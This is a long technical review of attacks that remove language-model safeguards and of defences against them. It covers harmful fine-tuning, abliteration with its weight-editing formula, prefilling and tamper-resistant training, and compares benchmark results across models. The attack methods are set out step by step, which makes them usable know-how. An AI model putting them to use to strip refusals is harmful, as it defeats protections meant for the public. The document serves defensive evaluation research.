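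**Adding safety examples** to the training data lowers the success rate by an amount that depends on the mix of examples. Qi and colleagues added refusals to their 100 harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 72.1% with 10 refusals, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. With the harmless Alpaca data, it fell from 31.8% to about 20%, and increasing the refusals from 250 to 1,000 made no further difference. The rate never returned to its level before tuning. A tester who doesn't know how many safety examples the provider adds can't tell whether a low score would stay low with a larger training file.

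Providers can also limit which weights the training may change. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, start from the observation that no small group of weights holds the refusal behaviour. Their method works in four steps:

1. Run harmful requests with refusals through the model and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Find the directions in which those inputs vary most, and rewrite each weight matrix W in those directions as W̃ = W × U, where the columns of U are the directions.
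3. Measure how strongly the loss on the refusals depends on each new weight, by adding up the size of its gradient over the examples.
4. Freeze the most important weights and let the customer's data change the rest.

After Llama 2 7B was tuned on an ordinary task, its attack score, averaged over plain requests and three jailbreaks, was 53.8 with nothing frozen, 34.0 with a tenth of the original weights frozen and 18.4 with half of them frozen. Freezing a tenth of the rewritten weights brought it to 14.7. This is good evidence that a provider can reduce accidental damage, but it doesn't show what happens when the training file is designed as an attack. A method that works against one attack may also fail against another. Xie's attack with ten harmless examples still succeeded on 92.1% of requests under the constrained loss proposed in Qi's 2024 paper, which keeps the first few tokens of a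 response close to the original model's.

If a provider **tests each tuned model** and blocks those that fail, the published success rates come only from models that passed. Whether a model passes also depends on the test questions. Qi and colleagues built a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but to 63.3% of requests containing a cue that only the attacker knew. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) gives such hidden conditions as a reason why the usual tests of the data and the model fall short. A jailbreak-tuned model poses a milder version of this problem, since a tester who doesn't know the jailbreak may see an ordinary level of refusal.

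The threshold can also change. In the OpenAI forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a GPT-4.1 mini model had failed OpenAI's test after training on a file that had passed before with the same settings. According to the reply, OpenAI had updated its system to prevent this from happening again. An outside tester who encountered the fault would have recorded an improvement in safety that was due only to an error in the test.

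**Filtering the answers** lowers an attack's success rate without changing the model. It may also explain the oddest result in the GPT-4o table, where three kinds of tuning gave lower success rates than no tuning. Kazdan and colleagues guess that OpenAI moderates tuned models more strictly. The guess is plausible, but the evidence is slight. With 300 test requests, 8.6% and 4.3% correspond to about 26 and 13 harmful answers, and chance could produce a gap that large about one time in thirty. The paper also states in one place that the team tested no other attack on commercial models, which seems to contradict the table. On open-weight models, where the researchers controlled the filter, their attack succeeded on 35% to 66% of requests without it and on 31% to 47% when Llama Guard 3 checked the answers. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and a provider could run a stronger classifier.

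*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an attack on GPT-4 that got past all four checks.

The four checks can be put into one rough formula for an attacker's whole attempt:

chance of a harmful answer = P(data pass) × P(tuned model passes) × P(model complies) × P(filter misses it)

Suppose these probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. Their product, 2.7%, understates the risk because an attacker needs only one accepted model. Getting one takes ten jobs on average, or about $500 at the $50 that Murphy's jobs cost, and each request to that model then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%. A test report should therefore state separately how many jobs the provider rejected and how often the accepted models complied. The provider's remaining advantage is that each failed job leaves a record, so an attacker who submits ten suspicious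 files may lose the account before one succeeds.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job have been unable to start one since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, the same has applied to organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job.

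OpenAI already offers fewer models for fine-tuning. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, all from April 2025, and no GPT-5 or GPT-6 model. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on 23 October, along with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models that researchers attacked in 2023. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second method, in which a customer-defined grader scores the model's answers and training favours the high-scoring ones. OpenAI offered it only for o4-mini, which had the same shutdown date. That leaves existing customers with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini for another month.

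OpenAI's notice does not attribute the closure to misuse or give any other reason for it. A customer who quoted the company's email in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that OpenAI might be saving money.

OpenAI will keep running fine-tuned models after the fine-tuning service ends, until it retires the base models. It has listed no shutdown date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who has already removed the refusals from a copy of GPT-4.1 can therefore keep using it after January, subject to whatever filters and monitoring OpenAI applies.

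The closure applies to OpenAI's own platform. The July 2025 study used Google's Vertex AI to tune Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models and Amazon's Bedrock to tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. Microsoft runs its own checks on tuning jobs on Azure. Even when all these services were open to new customers, the public attacks on them reached models at least a generation behind those the same companies sell today, so the published success rates for tuning do not measure GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

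From January, outside researchers will also be unable to repeat the OpenAI experiments or try new defences on the service. OpenAI can still tune its own models internally and test what an attacker could do with them. Attackers outside the company will be able to tune a current OpenAI model only if its weights leak.

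## What full weight access does to safeguards

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model faces none of the filters, monitoring or later fixes that protect a hosted one. The only safeguard left is whatever the developer trained into the weights. The attacker can make hundreds of altered versions in private, grade each with a public benchmark and keep the best.

Developers have rarely published tests of models with the safeguards removed. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents software for testing open-weight models, found no public evidence that the leading developers of these models had thoroughly tested what the models could do in that state.

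### Low-rank fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, which takes a lot of memory when the model is large. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually known as LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + B × A

W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and d columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. If d is 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. The correction is also a small file that an attacker can share with others who have the same model.

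Low-rank tuning is enough to remove refusals. In *TamperBench*, a benchmark of tampering attacks, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that low-rank tuning on harmful examples was almost as effective as full tuning, with average StrongREJECT scores of 0.81 and 0.82 respectively.

### Abliteration and the refusal direction

Abliteration removes refusals without any training. It rests on a finding by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, who studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each model, averaged the activations of each group and subtracted one average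 from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

This gives one candidate direction for each layer and token position they examined. They kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing little else. Scaling r to length 1 gives r̂, and this formula removes the direction from any activation x:

x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀ x)

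The number r̂ᵀx measures how far x points along the refusal direction. The formula subtracts that component and leaves the rest of x unchanged. In two dimensions, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), then r̂ᵀx is 2 and x′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂.

Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and every token. An attacker can get the same result permanently by editing each weight matrix that feeds into the activations:

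W′ = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

After this edit, the model can no longer produce activations along the refusal direction, and it runs like any other model. The edit requires a set of harmful requests but no harmful answers to train on, and it cost less than $5 in computing for a model with 70 billion parameters.

The experiments suggest that the direction helps cause refusals. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the direction was removed and far fewer afterward. Adding the direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, would not list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on the models' abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before, and 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2%. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions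 and conspiracy theories, fell slightly but consistently, perhaps because its questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

Abliteration's apparent effectiveness depended on whether the tester kept the developer's default system prompt. The table gives attack success rates on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set.

| Model | No attack | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
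|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

HarmBench's rules require the default system prompt, and a tester who followed them would conclude that Llama 2 70B largely withstands abliteration. But anyone with the weights can omit the system prompt, so the last column is the relevant one for an open-weight release.

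Later studies have complicated the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals of unclear requests. The directions differed, and removing them left other components of refusal in place. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work that found families of directions that can control refusal, and other work that separates a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. Arditi and colleagues had already said that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

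Removing one direction is often enough to suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used the same formula on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to check that its extracted directions controlled refusal. But when refusal is spread across several directions, removing one leaves some refusal behind. This may be why the abliterated Qwen3-Next Thinking in Struppek's study still failed to answer about a fifth of requests. A test that removes one direction therefore gives a lower bound on what editing activations can achieve.

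### TamperBench

Published tests of tampering are hard to compare because each uses its own attacks, settings and graders. Hossain and colleagues ran the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attack.

Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples: full tuning, low-rank tuning, tuning in several languages and three kinds of jailbreak-tuning. Two more use harmless data, in full and low-rank versions, to imitate a customer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth changes no weights and instead perturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt. For each pair of model and attack, software tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, for 7,560 trials in all. The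 reported result is the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials that satisfied

accuracy after the attack ≥ 0.9 × accuracy before it

where accuracy is the model's score on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning.

The cap on lost accuracy matters because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is true, and a badly damaged model can still write specific, convincing answers. Without the cap, the search favours settings that cause this damage. Under full fine-tuning, the settings with the highest StrongREJECT score cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%, whereas the cap required at least about 53%. Hossain and colleagues also tried a cap of 20%, which gave higher StrongREJECT scores, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The right cap depends on how much ability the attacker is willing to lose.

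The cap is imprecise. With 560 questions and an accuracy of 59%, the standard error is about 2 points and the cap allows a loss of 5.9, so a search over 40 trials will sometimes pass a model that lost slightly too much. When a model scores only 18% to begin with, the cap allows a loss of 1.8 points, about the size of the standard error, so damage is hard to distinguish from chance. The cap also uses MMLU-Pro as a proxy for every other ability. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding fell as much in 79% to 89% of cases. A drop in the MMLU-Pro score therefore usually comes with damage elsewhere, but a model that keeps its score may still have lost other abilities.

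All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, these scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning that sets helpfulness against safety training was the strongest attack on 14 models and averaged 0.84. The attack on the prompt's representation had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Harmless fine-tuning also raised scores, to an average of 0.35 on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

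Larger models' safeguards held up no better in a smaller test. Low-rank tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to a score of 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. These results are weak evidence about trillion-parameter models, which need far more expensive hardware to tune. The benchmark's nine attacks don't include abliteration, so the worst-case scores for some models could be higher than those reported.

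### Training a model to survive tampering

Since ordinary refusal training gives way so easily, researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards outlast an attack on the weights. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It starts by giving the model an ordinary safeguard, for example by scrambling its activations on text about biological weapons. It then repeats this loop:

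1. Copy the model and run a short simulated fine-tuning attack on the copy.
2. Measure how much dangerous ability the attacked copy has.
3. Change the original model's weights so that the next attacked copy will have less.
4. In the same update, penalise any change in how the model handles ordinary text.

Written as one objective, with θ for the weights, the training minimises

λ₁ × average over attacks of [danger(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × [loss of ordinary ability(θ)]

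The two λs set the balance between safety and usefulness. The choice of danger measure also mattered. When the goal was simply to maximise the attacker's training loss, the model learned to raise it for the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker recovered soon afterwards. Pushing the attacked copy towards giving every possible next word a similar probability worked better.

The TAR tests used Llama 3 8B Instruct and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge related to weapons but not instructions for making them, and random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The table shows accuracy before and after up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

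| Domain | No safeguard | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | Best earlier method, average after attack | Other subjects, without TAR and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR kept accuracy near guessing in tests where earlier methods lost almost all their effect, but it lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by 7 to 13 points. It was much less useful for protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded on an average of 63.9% of requests with TAR and 72.5% without it. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was weaker against low-rank tuning.

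Representation noising pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise at every layer, so that fine-tuning has nothing to recover. In its developers' tests, a model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after an attacker had tuned it on 10,000 harmful examples. During training, SEAM pushes the weight changes that would teach harmful text and those that would teach ordinary text in opposite directions, so fine-tuning on harmful text also reduces the model's general ability.

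### What the re-tests found

All of these claims depend on which attacks the developers tried. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare such claims to a safe's rating, which can certify that the safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it states the tools and the time. The researchers re-tested TAR and representation noising within each method's stated limits, which allowed only fine-tuning attacks.

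Small changes to the original tests were enough to undo both defences. Those tests always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. For representation noising, the most successful of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one at two of the three learning rates. For TAR, the original paper reported that two of three biosecurity attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. In the re-test, the most successful of the five runs exceeded 60% accuracy for each of the three attacks. A widely used training program also broke both defences more reliably than the programs their developers had written.

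Qi and colleagues also found that in the attacks TAR stopped, the training loss shot up in the first few steps because the weight changes were so large that they wrecked the model. When the researchers started the training with smaller weight changes, the spike largely disappeared and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR had apparently made the model hard to train in the usual way, but much of the knowledge was still there.

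Two further experiments support this reading. In one, Qi and colleagues asked an early TAR model the biosecurity questions in ordinary chat format and read its full answers instead of comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without any tampering. A later version fixed this fault but became overly sensitive to harmless biology questions. In the other, they tuned the TAR model on the biology text it was supposed to remember, and its accuracy on the dangerous questions largely recovered. Tuning on a hundred harmless examples likewise restored much of the harmful behaviour that representation noising had suppressed. Training on unrelated data should not have brought the information back if it had been gone.

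Averaging results across attacks can also hide a failure. The later version of the TAR paper averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology data with different settings. If 24 attacks left accuracy at 25% and four raised it to 65%, the average would be about 31%, which looks safe, but an attacker who tried all 28 would get 65%.

TamperBench extends the re-tests to seven defences, which Hossain and colleagues rebuilt and applied to three models with 8 billion parameters. Four changed the average score under harmful attacks by no more than 0.04 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to under 10%, and the average score under these attacks was still at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

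Some defences did help against a weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps and data that were 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength low-rank attack, no configuration brought the score below 0.82. Such defences may still be useful against accidental damage, or for a provider that controls the fine-tuning itself.

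Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measured safety and ability throughout a fine-tuning attack, every 100 steps, instead of only at the end. Their score at each point is

(1 − accuracy on biosecurity questions) × average accuracy on general tests

and they average it over 500 steps. The version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with TAR came last of eleven models, at 0.145, compared with 0.316 for the undefended Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. TAR's safety component was 0.917, the equivalent of 8% accuracy on questions where guessing gives 25%. Its average on the general tests was only 14%. A model that scores below chance on both is probably failing to give answers in a readable form, so the high safety figure partly reflects a broken model. Hossain and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale. Their TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% without it, and 8 points of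 the loss came from not answering in the requested format.

### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

All the defences above assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, instead tried abliteration and prefilling on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct defended with either SEAM or TAR. The abliteration attack edited one layer at a time at three strengths, producing 96 versions of the model. A request counted as answered if any version gave a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates on two public sets of harmful requests.

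| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Refusal training only | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | Refusal training only | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |

SEAM offered almost no protection against abliteration, which makes sense because only fine-tuning triggers its damage. Prefilling added little, but the researchers used one fixed, generic opening, and openings of that kind did poorly in Struppek's tests.

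Counting the best of 96 versions favours the attacker, so Kuo and colleagues also tested the attack with fewer versions. One version picked at random succeeded on only 4% of BeaverTails requests against SEAM. One version chosen in advance on separate requests succeeded on 58%, and ten chosen this way succeeded on 70%. The attack therefore depends on finding the right layer, and an attacker with the weights can search for it privately.

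TAR appears to resist abliteration better, but the evidence is inconsistent. On a third test set, HarmBench, the paper gives the success rate of the full abliteration search against TAR as 33% in one place and 77% in another. In a later experiment on BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded on 83% of requests against TAR, compared with 26% in the table. The set-up must have changed, since the success rate without any defence also rose, from 85% to 99%, but protection that varies this much isn't dependable. TAR also reduced the model's accuracy on general knowledge from 68.0% to 47.4%, and abliteration didn't restore it. Kuo and colleagues note that an attacker could send harmful requests to the altered model and everything else to a normal one, so general ability lost in an attack matters only to the extent that the harmful task needs it.

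Their own defence simulates abliteration during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning. Used alone on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it limited the success rate of abliteration to 67% and of fine-tuning to 43%, compared with 76.6% for fine-tuning on the undefended model. On a small Gemma model, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

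*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports the same weakness in Qwen3.5-9B, in a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard, and in a small model whose safety training began in pretraining. Prefilling with a malicious system prompt, or removing the refusal direction, substantially raised the rate of harmful answers. Defences against fine-tuning seem to fail here for the reason Qi and colleagues identified: the knowledge is still in the model, and the safeguard only makes one way of reaching it harder.

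### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some models on all the data and others on data with text about biological threats removed.

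The filter had two stages. The first flagged any training document containing at least two key terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. The other 91.6% of training documents went straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether each flagged document was really about the unwanted subject, using less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers also tried a stricter version that removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total.

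The models' knowledge was tested with a version of the WMDP biosecurity questions that removes shortcuts. In the original set, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. On questions where the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall noticeably.

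The researchers attacked these models for much longer than earlier studies had, fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, which took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models regained much less of the missing knowledge than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, a test that TAR and representation noising had failed, left the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats unchanged. The same test quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful text. These results are the best evidence so far of a safeguard that survives tampering, because they show that the knowledge was mostly missing rather than hidden.

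Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with it, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This weakness matters most for an agent with a search tool, which could find papers that the attacker would not.

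Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic text from the training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that facts about virology are precise and come from a few documents, while a tendency to be offensive or to comply with harmful requests can emerge from ordinary text. Training on deliberately false documents about biological threats did no better than filtering, and often increased the filtered models' scores.

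The study used small models without chat training and gave them only multiple-choice questions and similar tests of knowledge. It did not measure their ability to plan an attack. Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers need, and stricter filters remove more of it.

The cost of the attack is the other limit. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, estimates that the computing for those 10,000 steps would cost about $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands, and think the data would be harder to obtain. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker might be able to collect cheaper data, but nobody has measured how well that would work.

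Computing also gets cheaper, so a safeguard has to be stronger than today's attackers require. The post calculates the cost that it must impose now as

cost today = attacker's budget × (yearly fall in cost)^years

For a safeguard to still cost more than $10,000 to break in three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 to break today if costs fall by a factor of 1.4 a year, as hardware trends suggest. If better algorithms bring the factor to 4.2, it would have to cost about $740,000 today. The second estimate assumes algorithms make tampering cheaper as fast as they make training cheaper, which nobody has shown. The $200 estimate is for a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the post reports finding no published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with size. Larger models cost more per training step, but they also learn from fewer examples and may infer the missing facts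 from related ones.

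## When the ranking of models changes with access

Someone choosing between models usually sees a single ranking, most often from tests in which the attacker could only send messages. More access never makes a model safer in the worst case, but it can weaken one model much more than another. As access grows, the order of two models can behave in three ways:

- In a reversal, model A resists better than model B at one tier and worse at another.
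- In compression, extra access brings both models close to total failure, so their remaining order means little.
- In a stable order, the same model resists better at both tiers, by more than chance would explain.

If the ranking of models stays the same as attackers gain more access, a chat test is enough to choose the safer model. If greater access brings the scores closer together, the models differ mainly in how capable they are once they comply. If the ranking reverses, the choice depends on what access attackers will have.

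### Eleven open-weight models with and without prefilling

Struppek and colleagues tested the same open-weight models with plain requests and with prefilled answers, so their results are well suited to comparing rankings. The table shows results on the 179 ClearHarm requests for the largest chat model in each of eleven series. An answer counts as harmful only if both judges flagged it. The first column gives the best of 23 groups of five plain tries. For GPT-OSS-120B, the prefill columns give results from runs that skip the model's reasoning, which anyone who can prefill a model on their own computer can also do.

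| Model | No prefill | Best prefill strategy | Any of 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.9% | 81.6% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
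| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | 1.1% | 43.0% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 0.6% | 87.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

Three models each answered only one of 179 requests without prefilling, so they would appear equally safe in a test that didn't use it. With the best prefill strategy, they answered 32.4%, 87.7% and 90.5% of requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking also rarely answered without prefilling, but answered more than nine in ten requests with it. Without prefilling, it answered half as many requests as GLM-4.7, but prefilling worked on it much more often, so the ranking of the two models reversed. Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest rates in both prefill columns.

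### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau is a standard measure of agreement between two rankings. Take every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if the same model is the weaker one in both tests and discordant if the order flips. Then

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if three models finish in the order A, B, C in one test and A, C, B in the other, two pairs are in the same order in both tests and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3.

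Tied models form pairs that are neither concordant nor discordant. A common version of the formula adjusts for this:

τ = (concordant − discordant) / √((all pairs − ties in test 1) × (all pairs − ties in test 2))

The eleven models form 55 pairs. Between the "no prefill" and "best prefill strategy" columns, 35 pairs are concordant, 17 are discordant and 3 are tied, so

τ = (35 − 17) / √(52 × 55) ≈ 0.34

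This agreement is weak and may be due to chance, since two unrelated rankings of eleven models would give a tau at least this far from zero about one time in six.

Sampling error also makes the ranking uncertain. Each request changes a model's success rate by 0.56 percentage points, so Qwen3-2507 Thinking ranks below three other models without prefilling only because it answered two requests instead of one. At a success rate near 90%, two models need to differ by about 6 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Six of the eleven models lie between 87.2% and 91.6% with the best strategy, and their order could easily change if the test were repeated.

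Keeping only the pairs whose gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors both with and without prefilling leaves 26 pairs, of which 20 keep their order and 6 flip. In all six reversals, GLM-4.7 or Qwen3 32B looks worse than the other model without prefilling and better with it. Both change places with Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, and GLM-4.7 also changes places with the two Qwen Instruct models. Of the 20 stable pairs, 14 involve one of the two Qwen Thinking models and 5 more involve DeepSeek-R1. The ranking from plain requests was therefore fairly reliable at the two ends but unreliable in the middle.

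This check is rough because it treats the two models' results as independent, although both answered the same requests, and doesn't account for choosing the best of 23 strategies. Struppek and colleagues also ran Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory, which may have changed how often they refused.

The agreement disappears on the StrongREJECT requests. The rankings with and without prefilling put 22 pairs of models in the same order and 32 in the opposite order, with 1 tie, so tau is about −0.18. DeepSeek-R1 was the weakest of the eleven models without prefilling, answering 17.3% of the requests, but the third most resistant to the best prefill strategy, at 66.8%. Even the weakest model answered few requests without prefilling, so the models were close together to begin with. A negative tau this small could also be chance. Tau is weakly positive on one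 set of requests and weakly negative on the other, so there is no good evidence that the ranking without prefilling predicts the ranking with it.

### Compression

In the last column of the table, nine of the eleven models fall between 96.1% and 100%, so an attacker with enough prefills gets an answer to nearly every request from any of them. These nine models are at most seven requests apart, so ranking them is pointless. The rank correlation (tau) between this column and the first is 0.25, lower than for the best single strategy.

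Fine-tuning also leaves models with similar scores. In FAR.AI's February 2025 comparison, four models that had refused almost everything all scored above 80% after tuning. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that Hossain and colleagues tampered with had average StrongREJECT scores of 0.82 to 0.85 under harmful attacks. Scores did not consistently follow model size either. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Qwen3-8B under low-rank tuning but slightly lower (0.88 against 0.89) under the strongest kind of jailbreak-tuning.

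Models with similar StrongREJECT scores can differ in how dangerous they are, because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct. Among models that all comply, the most knowledgeable one is probably the most useful to an attacker, but ranking models by attack success rate doesn't identify it.

### How the judge can create or remove a reversal

The contrast between Kimi-K2-Thinking and GLM-4.7 depends on who grades the answers. Struppek and colleagues also report the results for each judge alone.

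| Model | No prefill, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | No prefill, Qwen3Guard | Best prefill, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Best prefill, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 23.5% | 24.6% | 84.4% | 87.7% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 11.7% | 52.0% | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.8% | 69.8% | 88.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1.7% | 6.7% | 87.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.2% | 46.4% | 91.6% | 100% |

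When GPT-OSS-Safeguard grades the responses, Kimi-K2-Thinking is safer than GLM-4.7 without prefilling and less safe with it. When Qwen3Guard grades them, Kimi-K2-Thinking is less safe in both tests, so the ranking does not reverse. The choice of grader affects the results for Qwen3-Next Instruct even more. It goes from being one of the models that refuse most firmly to giving harmful answers to seven in ten plain requests.

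The judges probably differ because they measure different things. Qwen3Guard's yes-or-no label can flag a vague answer on a dangerous subject even when GPT-OSS-Safeguard rates that answer as giving little help. Requiring both judges to agree is a cautious way to combine them, and the researchers describe the result as a lower bound.

Requiring both judges to agree also creates much of the spread between models. With the best strategy, attack success rates across the eleven models range from 32.4% to 96.1% when both judges must agree, from 84.4% to 96.6% under GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone, and from 87.7% to 100% under Qwen3Guard alone. Under either judge alone, prefilling therefore appears to defeat all these models about equally. Qwen3-Next Thinking's lead also shrinks, and GLM-4.7 resists slightly better under GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone. The safest reading is that prefilling erases most of the differences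 between these models, and that any advantage Qwen3-Next Thinking has depends heavily on the definition of a harmful answer.

### Protection outside the model

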